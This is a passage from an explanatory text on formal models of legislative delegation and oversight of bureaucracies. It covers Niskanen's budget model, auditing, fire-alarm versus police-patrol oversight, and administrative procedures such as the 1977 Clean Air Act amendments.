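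The results depend on what makes overruling difficult. If larger changes are harder to make, the staff can exaggerate their draft so that the head's partial correction brings it to the policy they wanted. The head's views then make no difference to policy. If the head sees only some of the drafts, and the head and staff disagree enough, the staff will submit their own ideal policy and hope the head doesn't see it. Policy then follows the head some of the time and the staff otherwise, so the president should want both to have views as close as possible to the president's own, and the ally principle holds again.

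Jo also assumes that no available official agrees exactly with the president. If the staff did, the president would get the right policy from any head whose views were not too far from the president's own. The model is therefore a reason not to choose the closest head without considering the staff, but the president would still want allies at both levels. Jo and Rothenberg (2014) published a later version of the model in *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* and reached the same conclusion, that hierarchy is enough to undercut the principle.

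Hierarchy also complicates comparisons of divided and unified government, which assume that Congress trusts an agency less when a president of the other party appoints its head. If the agency's staff lean to one side of Congress and the president leans to the other, an opposition appointee may bring policy closer to what Congress wants, and Congress should delegate more. Jo thought this could explain the mixed evidence. Craig Volden's 2002 study of state welfare laws from 1935 to 1996 found no association between divided government and delegation. Palus and Yackee's *Partisan Alignment and Delegation to the U.S. Bureaucracy* (2017) also challenged the idea that officials get more latitude when they share a party with the politicians above them.

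Jo also had a statistical objection to the Medicaid study. Huber and colleagues added two estimated effects together without reporting how the estimates were correlated, so readers cannot calculate the margin of error on the total.

### Few facts and half-informed agents

Some decisions depend on only a few possible facts. In the example from *Random Cap*, the harm is either 0.4 or 0.9, and the legislature permits only those two limits. Any agency with a bias below 0.25 will always pick the right limit, so the legislature has no reason to prefer a bias of 0.05 to one of 0.2.

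When more facts are possible, the agent's bias usually matters again. Anesi and Seidmann showed that the principal's loss still rises with the agent's bias in their finite model, so the least biased of several equally expert agents is still a good choice. Only the prediction that less biased agents get more discretion fails when differences in bias are small, because such differences usually just shift the permitted decisions upwards.

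The half-informed official also becomes more attractive when the legislature can restrict the options. Suppose an official with a bias of 0.2 knows only whether the harm is above or below one half, and may set the limit only at 0.25 or 0.75. If the harm is in the lower half, the official would like a limit of 0.45, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75. The official therefore makes the right choice each time, and the legislature's loss is 0.021. With a fully informed official of the same bias, the loss is 0.029 even under the best cap, because that official can use detailed knowledge to push most limits up by 0.2. The loss would still be 0.021 with a half-informed official whose bias is 0.24, so the legislature should prefer that official to the fully informed one with a bias of 0.2.

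Anesi and Seidmann proved that, with at least four possible facts, at every intermediate level of bias some less informed agent serves the principal better than the expert does. They concluded that evidence that political appointees are less expert does not prove that presidents sacrifice competence for loyalty. But a legislature could use this result deliberately only if it knew exactly which facts each candidate cannot tell apart.

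### What the principal has to know

In the standard model, a principal choosing between equally expert agents needs to know only which one's preferences are closer to its own. To set the right cap on an agent's choices, it needs to know how large the agent's bias is. Suppose a legislature believes that an agency's bias is 0.2 and caps the agency's policy choice at 0.8, but the bias is really 0.4. The legislature's expected loss will be 0.088, slightly worse than the 0.083 from deciding alone. The correct cap, 0.6, would have given a loss of 0.075.

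Uncertainty about bias also makes the principal's attitude to risk matter again. Suppose one candidate's record shows a bias of 0.2, and another has no record and is equally likely to have a bias of 0 or 0.35. The second is closer on average, at 0.175. But if the principal's loss is the square of the distance and the agent has full discretion, the expected loss is 0.040 with the first candidate and 0.061 with the second. If losses are proportional to distance, the second candidate is better. It is therefore clear which candidate is closest only when the principal knows their views fairly well.

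Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, studied a proposer who needs the approval of a veto player with unknown preferences. Under what they consider reasonable conditions, the proposer should let the veto player choose any policy between the existing one and the proposer's ideal. The veto player then often gets exactly what it wants, and the proposer loses most of its bargaining power.

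Ignorance about the facts does less damage to the ally principle. Even in the worst-case model of He and colleagues, the loss from an unconstrained agency depends only on its bias, so an agency with preferences closer to the principal's is still better.

A principal needs much more information to choose a more distant agent than to choose an ally. A president who appoints a strict head to offset lax career staff has to know which way the staff lean and how hard they are to overrule. If the staff actually want limits 0.4 stricter than the president does, a head who wants them 0.2 stricter will accept the staff's draft unchanged, and the president will lose 0.16. An ally would have limited the loss to 0.04 whichever way the staff leaned. On these numbers, the president should appoint the strict head only if at least 75 per cent sure that the staff are lax.

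## Budget models in which only the agency knows its costs

In budget models, an agency uses private knowledge of its own costs to obtain money, rather than to shift policy as in the soot example. A legislature that wants factories inspected may know how much it values cleaner air but not whether an inspection should cost 30 or 60.

The economist William Niskanen published the first version of the best-known model in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968). He published the full version in his 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, where he concluded that most agencies are too large and grow too fast.

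### Niskanen's model

The head of the agency wants the largest possible budget. Niskanen argued that salary, power, reputation and patronage all rise with the budget, and that even public-spirited officials need money to make changes. The legislature is passive. It reveals the most it would pay for each amount of work. The agency then offers a fixed amount of work for a fixed total budget. The legislature can only accept or reject the offer, and it accepts any that is even slightly better than nothing.

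Suppose *Q* inspections are worth 100*Q* − *Q*²/2 to the legislature and cost 60 each. One more inspection is then worth 100 − *Q*, which equals its cost when *Q* is 40, so the efficient number is 40. Those inspections are worth 3,200 and cost 2,400, leaving a surplus of 800.

The agency instead seeks the largest budget it can get. The total amount the legislature will pay rises until *Q* reaches 100, but the budget must cover the cost of the inspections the agency promises, so 100*Q* − *Q*²/2 must be at least 60*Q*. This holds only up to 80 inspections, so the agency offers 80 for a budget of 4,800, which equals their cost. The first 40 inspections produce a surplus of 800, and the next 40 eliminate it because each is worth less than it costs.

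The legislature would prefer 40 inspections for 2,400 but doesn't know this is possible. As David Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the agency exaggerates the cost of any smaller output. A search for waste would find none, because the agency carries out every inspection as cheaply as it can.

If an inspection costs only 30, the agency does hide slack. The legislature will not pay for more than 100 inspections, because it places no value on any more. The agency therefore asks for 5,000, spends 3,000 on 100 inspections, and has 2,000 left for unnecessary staff or comfortable offices. In this example, slack appears whenever the unit cost is below 50, and further savings then do not raise the agency's budget. The agency has a reason to economize when the unit cost is above 50, since cutting it from 60 to 55 would raise the budget from 4,800 to 4,950. Niskanen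 thought this could explain why agencies both try to cut costs and waste large sums.

### Who makes the offer

The agency's power depends on what happens if the legislature refuses its proposed budget. In Niskanen's model, refusal means no inspections. In Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's 1978 model, which Gill (1995) summarizes in *Formal Models of Legislative/Administrative Interaction*, spending returns to its previous level instead. Suppose that level is 20 inspections for 1,200, which gives the legislature a gain of 600. The agency must then offer a gain of at least 600, and the largest budget it can obtain is 3,600, for 60 inspections.

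Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, objected that a legislature would be irrational to reveal its valuation and let the agency choose. In their model, the agency quotes a price per unit and a committee decides how many units to buy. Their example was a dispute over military aircraft, in which the Harrier jet had a fixed price of $4.6 million and the committee seemed able to order as many as it liked. Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, argued that Niskanen's result holds only if the agency can charge the legislature the most it would pay for each successive unit.

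With a unit cost of 60, having the agency quote a price is enough to restore the efficient result, even if the agency knows exactly how the committee will respond. The agency would sell 40 inspections for 2,400 by quoting its true cost, but only 30 for 2,100 by quoting 70. With a unit cost of 30, however, the agency can get a larger budget by exaggerating. Quoting its true cost would bring in 2,100 for 70 inspections, whereas quoting 50 would bring in 2,500 for 50. Claar (1998), in *An Incentive-Compatibility Approach to the Problem of Monitoring a Bureau*, credits the economist Dennis Mueller with the general rule that overstating the price enlarges the budget only where demand is inelastic, meaning that a price rise reduces purchases by a smaller proportion.

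An agency that exaggerates its costs produces too little, whereas Niskanen argued that agencies produce too much. Agencies can also produce too much in Miller and Moe's model if unit costs rise with output, because the committee pays the average cost and ignores the higher cost of the last units.

Miller and Moe's remedy was for the committee to conceal its demand and make the agency go first, by stating how much it would produce at each possible price. An agency that cannot tell whether a higher quote would raise or lower its budget does best to report its true average cost. The results with a unit cost of 30 are:

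| Arrangement | Inspections | Budget | Slack or profit | Legislature's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer | 100 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Agency quotes a price, knowing demand | 50 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Private contractor quotes a price, knowing demand | 35 | 2,275 | 1,225 | 613 |
| Agency quotes a price, not knowing demand | 70 | 2,100 | 0 | 2,450 |

Niskanen had recommended private supply and competition. Miller and Moe found that a private monopolist would usually serve the legislature worse than an agency, because it charges more and produces less. Competition among agencies always helped in their model, since rival bids reveal costs.

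Politicians who campaign on the programmes they support find it difficult to hide their demand for them, and the agency gets another clue to that demand from each year's budget. Miller and Moe replied that committees change their members and priorities, so old clues go out of date, while the agency's wish for a larger budget is easy to guess.

Niskanen's book was more complex than its reputation suggests. The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) notes that the book began with a passive legislature but later let legislators pursue their own interests. Niskanen argued that the members who most want a programme tend to control the committee that oversees it, and that this committee presents the full legislature with a single proposal.

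Miller and Moe showed that such a committee can bring back Niskanen's result, but they blamed the legislature for it. Suppose three equal groups of legislators share the cost equally. The committee's group values the first inspection at 67, the middle group at 33 and the third group at nothing. Even if the agency honestly reports a cost of 60, the committee will propose 80 inspections, the most the middle group will accept. The committee's group gains 2,667, and the third group loses the same amount. Miller and Moe doubted that this was typical, because studies of Congress had found the appropriations committees frugal.

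### Monitoring and audits

A legislature can also check what the agency reports. Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen (1985), in *Bureaucratic Expertise versus Legislative Authority*, modelled politicians who expect deception and set up a monitoring system to counter it. They assumed that legislators can observe an agency's activities more easily than its results. As Gill explains, members of Congress can find out what a tank should cost but not how much security it adds. Under some conditions the agency will overstate its costs and understate the benefits of its programmes. Understating benefits can help the agency because a legislature that thinks each tank adds little security may decide it needs more tanks.

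Monitoring can help even if it is not very accurate. Suppose the agency with a unit cost of 30, which would otherwise quote 50, knows that the chance of detection rises by one percentage point for each 1 it adds to its true cost. If its head considers detection as bad as losing 2,000 from the budget, the agency's best quote falls to 40. The chance of detection at that price is only 10 per cent, but the legislature's gain rises from 1,250 to 1,800, so monitoring is worthwhile if it costs less than 550.

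Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen also found that a risk-averse agency head will exaggerate less if the legislature makes its demand or its penalties harder to predict. But Gill notes that some risk-averse heads in the model become more deceptive when conditions are less certain.

In *Agency Budgets, Cost Information, and Auditing* (1989), the political scientist Jeffrey Banks considered when a legislature would pay for an audit. In his model, an agency that knows its costs requests a budget, and the legislature can pay to learn those costs before it decides on the request.

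Suppose, as a simplified example, that a programme worth 3,200 costs either 1,200 or 2,400, with equal probability. Without audits, the agency always asks for 2,400, and the legislature gains 800. Now suppose an audit costs 200. If it exposes a false request, the legislature pays only the true cost, and the agency's head suffers a penalty as bad as losing 2,400.

The legislature cannot deter every false request. If the agency never exaggerated, the legislature would save money by not auditing, and the agency would then gain by exaggerating. In equilibrium, a low-cost agency exaggerates one time in five, and the legislature audits a third of the high requests. The legislature's expected gain is 1,280, compared with 1,400 if it knew the agency's cost. A heavier penalty would let it audit less often but would not make the agency more honest, because the rate of exaggeration depends on the cost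 of an audit relative to the money the audit can save. If an audit cost more than 600, the legislature would never audit.

A legislature that cannot audit an agency can still get it to report its costs honestly by paying it to do so. In Claar's model, the agency wants as much spare money as possible, and the legislature designs its payments so that lying brings no advantage. Suppose an inspection costs either 30 or 60, with equal probability. The legislature buys only 10 inspections from an agency that reports a cost of 60, which reduces what a low-cost agency could gain by lying. It buys 70 from an agency that reports 30, and pays 300 more than they cost. The agency tells the truth, but the legislature's expected gain is 1,250, compared with 1,625 if it knew the cost.

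### Whether officials maximize budgets

Niskanen moved away from the assumption that officials simply want the largest budget. In *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, Niskanen (1975) gave them more complex motives, and Niskanen (1996) reassessed the original framework and called it clearly incomplete. The revised theory emphasizes the discretionary budget, the money left after the agency covers the minimum cost of its output.

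This changes the model's prediction about the size of government, which now does the right amount of work but charges too much for it. If each inspection costs 60, an agency that wants the largest discretionary budget and can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will propose the efficient 40 inspections at a total price of 3,200. The inspections cost 2,400, so the agency keeps 800 as slack.

The original model also predicts that a fall in unit cost never reduces the budget. In the example, as unit cost falls, the budget rises until the cost reaches 50 and then stays the same. Research on public services has not supported the prediction that demand for them will look this elastic.

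*The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion 1991) collects studies of budget outcomes, officials' votes and political attitudes, and their behaviour under conservative governments. In his chapter, Robert Young found only a weak link between the growth of an agency's budget and its officials' careers, which undermines one of Niskanen's reasons for expecting officials to seek larger budgets. Votes and attitudes are less direct evidence, because an official may vote for a party that favours public spending without exaggerating costs at work, or vote for lower taxes and still defend a favourite programme.

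In 1996 the political scientist Julie Dolan surveyed senior federal executives about their spending preferences. Government Executive (2002) reported that fewer than 10 per cent wanted more spending on Social Security, compared with 47 per cent of the public. Across 15 programmes, the executives favoured higher spending than the public did only on the environment and foreign aid. This is good evidence against the idea that senior officials favour larger government in general. It is weaker evidence against Niskanen's model, in which an agency wants a larger budget than the legislature would choose if it knew the costs. An executive can want less spending than the public does and still want more than an informed Congress would provide.

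In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), the British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials care more about interesting work, congenial colleagues and closeness to political power than about the size of their budget. They may therefore prefer a small policy office to a large organization with many routine tasks, and may be willing to pass those tasks to other bodies. Dunleavy called this account of officials' motives bureau-shaping.

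Dunleavy also distinguished the money an agency spends on its own operations from the money it passes on. If a welfare ministry has a budget of 10 billion and pays 9.8 billion of it to claimants, a rise in benefit rates does little for its officials. Officials in an agency that spends most of its budget on its own staff have more to gain from growth. Even there, junior staff may receive most of the gains while senior officials do the work of arguing for the money. These differences explain why some agencies would seek larger budgets and others would not, although working conditions and prestige are harder to measure than budgets.

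The legislature can lose from the agency's information monopoly whether the agency wants a large total budget or a large discretionary one. Suppose again that an inspection costs 60. If the agency can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the legislature gains nothing with either motive. If the agency has to quote a price per inspection and knows the legislature's demand, an agency that wants a large total budget will quote 60, and the legislature will gain 800. An agency that wants a large discretionary budget will quote 80, and the legislature will gain only 200. A legislature that can verify the cost and refuse to pay more can gain 800 from either agency, less the cost of checking. It may use its own research office to check, and it can threaten to withhold funds if the agency's figures prove false.

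## Police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight

Oversight is the checking that legislators do after they have delegated a task, such as auditing an agency's costs. For decades, political scientists complained that Congress did too little of it. Hall and Miler (2008), in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, recall that John Bibby called oversight Congress's "neglected function" in 1968, and that other scholars thought expertise protected agencies from serious review. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina's point that voters seldom reward members for the time and effort that oversight takes.

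McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that the critics had looked for only one kind of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, Congress itself regularly inspects a sample of an agency's work. Legislators and their staff read documents, commission studies, visit offices and hold hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules that let affected parties complain, and acts when they do. Cities similarly send police officers out to look for crime but wait for somebody to report a fire. The terms have since entered official use, and the Congressional Research Service (2022) explains them in its oversight manual for Congress.

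McCubbins and Schwartz gave three reasons why legislators who want credit from their supporters would prefer fire alarms. First, legislators on patrol spend much of their time on decisions that harmed none of those supporters and miss many that did, while a complaint comes from somebody who will be grateful for help. Second, statutes are often too vague for an inspector to know what counts as a violation, and complaints let legislators work out what they want case by case. Third, the people who complain, and the agencies and courts that hear them, bear much of the cost of oversight.

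A committee that holds few hearings may therefore still have control. Cameron and Gordon (2021) point out in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* that an agency that expects complaints may comply without receiving any. But complaints would be just as rare if nobody outside the agency knew what it was doing.

### Deterrence and false complaints

Suppose a committee inspects 10 per cent of an agency's decisions at random. If it finds a violation, the agency loses whatever it gained and pays a penalty. On average, the agency keeps its gain from nine violations out of ten and pays the penalty for the other, so the penalty must exceed nine times the gain to deter it. Inspecting a quarter of the decisions would reduce that to three times the gain, but would take two and a half times as much work. Large penalties are hard to impose on a public agency, because a deep budget cut also hurts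 the people who use its services.

Complaints can direct the committee to violations only if they are reasonably accurate. Suppose the agency makes 1,000 decisions, of which 200 are violations, and every violation leads to a complaint. If half of the 800 compliant decisions also lead to a complaint, the committee receives 600 complaints, and only a third of them are about violations. If penalties for false complaints reduce that half to 5 per cent, the committee receives 240 complaints, and five-sixths of them are about violations.

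The table shows what a committee can do in each case if it has time for 100 investigations:

| How the committee chooses cases | Violations found | Chance of investigating any one violation | Penalty needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 10% | 9 |
| From complaints, when half of compliant decisions lead to one | 33 | 17% | 5 |
| From complaints, when 5% of compliant decisions lead to one | 83 | 42% | 1.4 |

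Successful deterrence reduces the share of complaints that are valid. If violations fell to 20 in 1,000 decisions and 5 per cent of compliant decisions still led to complaints, the committee would receive 69 complaints, 49 of them false. It could investigate them all, but it would have to keep doing so even though it would usually find nothing wrong. If it stopped, the agency could safely return to its old behaviour.

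### When to believe an informant

Lupia and McCubbins modelled how a legislator can learn from complaints even though the people who make them have their own interests. In their model, an agency proposes to replace an existing policy, and the legislator does not know exactly what the proposal would do. An informant who does know says that it is either better or worse for the legislator than the existing policy. A third party may then reveal the truth. The legislator can also spend resources to investigate, which is the model's version of a patrol, before accepting or rejecting the proposal.

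The informant is most believable when the legislator knows that they want the same outcome. If the legislator knows that they want opposite outcomes, the informant's report is worthless on its own. If the legislator is unsure, the legislator should give the report more weight the more likely it is that their interests match.

A penalty for lying can make even a hostile informant useful. On the soot scale from 0 to 1, suppose the existing limit has a strictness of 0.4 and the legislator wants 0.6, so any new limit between 0.4 and 0.8 is an improvement. An industry group that lies has a one-in-five chance of exposure, which would be as bad for it as a policy 0.5 further from its ideal, so its expected penalty is 0.1. The most it can gain by lying is the distance between the proposed limit and the existing one, so it will never lie about a change smaller than 0.1, which means any proposal between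 0.3 and 0.5. If it reports "better", the legislator can therefore rule out a limit between 0.3 and 0.4. The group may still lie about a larger change, such as a proposal of 0.1, because it has more to gain.

The penalty has no effect unless somebody can verify the report. Lupia and McCubbins suggested that legislators encourage rival groups to check each other's claims, since each would enjoy damaging the other's reputation. They also suggested that the Government Accountability Office could verify claims. Lobbyists have some reason to be honest anyway, because members have little time for meetings and may refuse to see a lobbyist who has misled them.

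Legislators can also learn from how much effort or money others spend. An agency that spends months drafting a rule must expect the change to be worth the trouble, so the legislator can rule out a trivial change. Similarly, a company that pays for a lawsuit reveals that it has a lot at stake, though not that the legislator would take its side. Congress can adjust how much effort or money these actions require through the procedures that create a right to complain.

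Except in a few extreme cases, none of the four conditions is necessary or sufficient by itself, but if none of them holds, a legislator will learn nothing from informants. If investigating also takes too many resources, a legislator who delegates in effect gives up control of the bureaucracy.

Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, thought the model's main example was wrong to place interest groups' views between those of Congress and the agency. In regulation, the groups are usually the winners and losers, such as polluters and the people who breathe the pollution. Their views are more extreme than those of legislators, who have to satisfy both. Bawn added that Congress generally knows what the Sierra Club and the National Coal Association want from air quality rules, but is less sure what the current rules achieve.

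If Bawn is right, legislators can seldom rely on shared interests and need penalties or verification instead. They can also learn from unexpected behaviour. A coal lobby would attack almost any stricter limit, so legislators learn little when it does, but if it accepts one, that suggests the cost is small.

Extreme informants may also complain too often. Cameron and Gordon describe research on American appeals courts, where a judge's dissent can alert the Supreme Court that colleagues have departed from its doctrine. A judge with extreme views may dissent over departures too small to be worth correcting, and the Court may then start to ignore that judge's dissents.

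### Complaints from only one side

Complaints can be misleading as a whole even if each one is true. Cameron and Gordon summarize a model by the economist Canice Prendergast in which clients complain when an official refuses them a benefit, but not when the official grants one by mistake. They compare this to students, who protest when a teaching assistant marks them too low but not too high. An official can therefore avoid complaints by granting requests, including those that should be refused.

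Officials who review drugs can most easily avoid trouble by rejecting them. Suppose Congress thinks that approving a harmful drug is exactly as bad as rejecting a good one. Approving a harmful drug causes a public complaint 80 per cent of the time, rejecting a good one does so only 10 per cent of the time, and officials receive the same reprimand for either complaint. If a drug has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, approving it carries a 16 per cent risk of a reprimand and rejecting it an 8 per cent risk. The officials will reject it, although it is four times as likely to be good as harmful. They will approve a drug only if the chance of harm is below one in nine, whereas Congress would want it approved whenever the chance is below one in two.

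In *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996) showed that when outside information is lopsided, a politician's rules for controlling the agency become lopsided too, and regulation becomes biased and inconsistent. In *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* (1998), they traced the bias to simple oversight methods and to information too crude for the complexity of what the agency regulates. An agency that overreacts to a well-publicized accident may therefore be responding sensibly to its overseers.

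In this example, Congress could restore the balance by punishing wrongful rejections eight times as heavily, but it would have to know how many go unreported.

The real FDA seems to have a bias of this kind. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argued that it worries too much about approving harmful drugs compared with withholding good ones, partly because it wants to avoid blame. Patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug often do not know it exists. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, from a website critical of the agency, identifies AIDS patients as a rare exception. They were organized and vocal, and officials came under pressure for withholding treatments. If this account is right, the pressure depended on how organized the victims were as well as on the harm.

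Officials can also act to prevent complaints. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, modelled public-spirited regulators who dislike criticism and so make inefficient decisions to keep interest groups quiet and mistakes hidden. A lack of complaints about such an agency is therefore weak evidence that it is doing good work. Prendergast's *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector* describes a choice between outside monitors, who make officials worry too much about being investigated, and internal monitors, who are biased against the agency's clients.

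### Which legislators respond

An alarm also has no effect unless a legislator acts on it. Hall and Miler studied a case from 1997, when the EPA was tightening its limits on soot and smog, and industry groups took their objections to Congress. Hall and Miler counted the substantive comments that each of the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee made for or against the rule, in letters to the EPA and at five hearings. They also interviewed 15 lobbyists, six for the rule and nine against it, and asked how often each had contacted each member's office.

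Both sides mostly lobbied members who already agreed with them. Industry lobbyists had more than three times as many contacts with allies as with uncommitted members, and almost six times as many as with opponents. Hall and Miler classified members using private ratings that health and environmental groups had compiled more than a month before the lobbying began, so the lobbying did not create these allies.

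The lobbying was associated with a large increase in activity. Hall and Miler estimated that a typical opponent of the rule would make about 2.5 comments with no industry contacts, about 4 with 30, and about 12.5 with 80. A typical supporter would make about one comment with no contacts from health and environmental groups and almost four with 30. Industry had the advantage because it made about twice as many contacts overall. It contacted nine members at least 30 times, whereas the health and environmental groups contacted only one member more than 30 times.

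Industry's campaign donations, as much as $153,000 to one member, made no measurable difference. The lobbyists' descriptions suggest that practical help mattered more. They explained research to staff and drafted hearing questions, and one recalled "panic calls" from young staffers who needed something for their member to ask.

Lobbyists may have concentrated on members they already expected to be active. Hall and Miler tested for this and found no sign of it, but a sample of 51 gives such tests little power. The rule was also unusually prominent, and most rules would attract less lobbying and perhaps less response. The study does not measure influence over the agency. President Clinton approved the stricter standards in June 1997 despite industry's larger effort.

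McCubbins and Schwartz emphasized that complainants save Congress the work of finding violations. In the case Hall and Miler studied, complainants also did much of the work of responding to those violations. Groups with only enough resources to complain are therefore at a disadvantage, even when Congress has given everyone the same right to complain.

### How much oversight takes place

The original complaint was about how much oversight Congress does, which depends on what one counts. For *Keeping tabs on the executive*, Selin and Moore (2023) collected records from 1999 to 2021 for the House and Senate committees with the broadest powers to investigate the executive. Together, the two committees held 3,061 oversight hearings, about 140 a year. They also produced 744 reports on their investigations and received 6,248 documents from the GAO.

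Only about 42 per cent of the committees' reports were connected to a hearing, so researchers who count only hearings miss a lot of oversight. For example, the House committee investigated a secret Facebook group in which Border Patrol agents joked about migrants' deaths, and published its findings without holding a hearing on the group. Staff from both parties jointly produced about 39 per cent of the reports. Selin and Moore found little relationship between divided government and any of the three activities, but their data cover only eleven Congresses.

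Some congressional oversight looks like patrolling. In 2011 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on whether catering contractors were overcharging the government. Its chair, Claire McCaskill, noted the empty seats and said the subject was "not the sexiest in Washington". Soon afterwards, Congress changed the Department of Agriculture's contracting powers.

These figures do not refute the claim that Congress neglects oversight. Oversight is the main job of these two committees, so they are unrepresentative of the rest. Nobody knows how many of the GAO's documents members or their staff read. The number sent to the House committee's chair also fell, from an average of 271 a year at the start of the period to 87 at the end. The counts also do not separate patrols from responses to complaints.

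MacDonald (2023), in *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy*, studied transcripts of hearings by another committee, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, from 1969 to 2018. MacDonald found that its oversight declined substantially from the late 1980s, as members paid less attention to what officials did and more to the policies themselves. Selin and Moore counted any hearing that was not mainly about a bill, including hearings on private industry. Congress could therefore hold many hearings by their definition while examining officials less closely.

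Oversight may still be worth the effort. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein concluded that it significantly affects how agencies behave. But when several committees oversee one agency, each may leave the work to the others.

### Harm that outsiders cannot see

A fire alarm breaks an agency's information monopoly only if someone outside the agency observes the harm. Residents near a factory can smell its smoke but cannot tell whether an inspector skipped a visit. Overcharging is even harder to notice. If an agency charges the legislature 50 for an inspection that costs 30, the factory's owner has no reason to complain and no single taxpayer loses enough to investigate, so the legislature needs an audit to discover the true cost.

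Better incentives for informants do not solve this problem. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 decisions are violations and that 5 per cent of compliant decisions lead to complaints, but outsiders can see only half of the violations. The committee receives 140 complaints, investigates them all and finds 100 violations. It has no evidence of the other 100, and no penalty will deter them because the chance of detection is zero. If it also inspected 100 of the remaining 860 decisions at random, it would find about 12 more. An agency that knows which violations outsiders can see has an incentive to commit only those they cannot see.

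## Administrative procedures and agency structure as means of control

Requiring an agency to publish its plans before acting on them gives outsiders a chance to object. In 1987 Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that politicians write such requirements partly to keep agencies to the policy the legislature agreed on. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), they added that corrective laws and other sanctions are weak remedies even when Congress knows exactly what an agency has done.

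Process here means matters such as who may take part in a decision and who has to prove what. Structure means how authority and resources are divided, and above all who can block a decision.

### Why Congress cannot simply restore its policy

Suppose the House wants a soot limit with a strictness of 0.7, the Senate wants 0.5 and the president wants 0.3. The existing limit is 0.1, so all three want a stricter one, and they agree on 0.4. Each can block a new law, ignoring veto overrides. If the agency sets 0.6 instead of 0.4, the House will not pass a correction, because 0.6 is closer to what it wants. No new law would change any limit between 0.3 and 0.7, because moving it in either direction would hurt at least one of the three.

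If the agency sets the limit at 0.9, all three will want to lower it, but they can no longer agree to return to 0.4. A limit of 0.9 is only 0.2 from the House's ideal, so the House will reject anything below 0.5. The new bargain will fall between 0.5 and 0.7.

McCubbins and colleagues found the same problem within a single chamber that decides by majority. A committee may have passed its bill with one colleague's support. Once the agency has moved policy, the best bill the committee can pass may need someone else's votes instead, and the first colleague ends up worse off.

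All three politicians can prefer to prevent the agency's departure beforehand, even though one of them may gain from it. Suppose the agency is equally likely to set 0.3 or 0.5, and each politician's loss is the square of the distance from the preferred limit. Each politician's average loss is then 0.01 higher than under a certain 0.4. They would also waste effort lobbying the agency against one another. The president needs procedures least, because a president who can dismiss the agency's head can change its course without a new law.

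The argument assumes that politicians and the agency deal with each other only once. McCubbins and colleagues acknowledge that more complicated patterns can arise in a lasting relationship, where an agency that wins this year may be punished for it in next year's budget.

### Early warning and stacked decks

When legislators don't know exactly what they want and so can't write it into the law, they can still decide whom the agency must hear from and what it must prove before it acts.

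Under the Administrative Procedure Act's ordinary procedure, called notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments before it issues a final one. The final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. Courts have added that the agency must release the critical data behind its proposal and answer the important comments (Asimow 1994, *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits*). If the final rule is not a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, the agency has to propose it again. Some statutes also require a hearing like a trial, with witnesses and cross-examination.

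Critics have long complained that administrative procedures cause delay, but McCubbins and colleagues argued that delay is part of their value to politicians. Once a rule takes effect, the people who benefit from it will organize to defend it. Before then, members of the enacting coalition can agree to block all departures from their bargain, while none of them yet knows which ones they would favor.

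Procedures can also favour particular groups, which is known as deck-stacking. One method is to choose who bears the burden of proof. In the United States, the maker of a new drug has to prove that it is safe, whereas the law at the time left the government to prove that a chemical was dangerous. Suppose the evidence shows that, of 100 products, 30 are safe and 10 are dangerous, and leaves the other 60 in doubt. Makers can sell 30 of the products if they must prove safety, but 90 if the agency must prove danger. Legislators who choose the rule therefore decide whether the 60 doubtful products can be sold, without knowing anything about them individually.

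Congress can also pay for some groups to take part in agency proceedings. Suppose it costs 50,000 to prepare evidence for a hearing. A company with 2 million at stake will pay that. Ten thousand residents with 300 each at stake have more to lose in total, but none of them would pay it alone. If Congress refunds the cost, the agency will hear from the residents too. An agency with a large research budget also depends less on what companies choose to tell it.

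McCubbins and colleagues expected the favoured groups to be those the enacting coalition represented. The agency would then face much the same pressures as the legislators had faced when they passed the law. If those groups later changed their minds, the agency would follow them without new legislation, an effect McCubbins and colleagues call an autopilot.

### The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977

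Their main example began with an unexpected court ruling. The 1970 Clean Air Act required the EPA to set national air quality standards. In 1972 the Sierra Club, an environmental group, won a ruling that the EPA must also keep air that was already clean from getting much worse. The EPA issued rules to do this in 1974. Congress argued about them until 1977, when it passed a law that differed little in substance from the EPA's rules.

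McCubbins and colleagues doubted that Congress had wanted this policy in 1970, since Congress would hardly have needed years of debate to confirm its own intention. They argued that the policy survived because the House gained from it. Strict rules for clean regions discouraged industry from moving there, which protected existing factories elsewhere. In 1977, 22 of the 43 members of the responsible House committee came from the industrial Northeast and Midwest, while nine of the 15 members of the Senate committee came from largely rural states, which wanted growth.

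Neither chamber could get its way on the policy itself, so both turned to the EPA's procedures and powers:

| Issue | House proposal | Senate position | Law of 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the EPA needs to defend a rule in court | More than before | No change | No change |
| Public hearings on rules | Cross-examination of witnesses | No such requirement | Written rebuttals only |
| Veto of EPA rules by a single chamber | Yes | No | No |
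| The EPA's lawyers in court | Its own, in most cases | Issue not raised | Justice Department, with a formal role for the EPA's lawyers |
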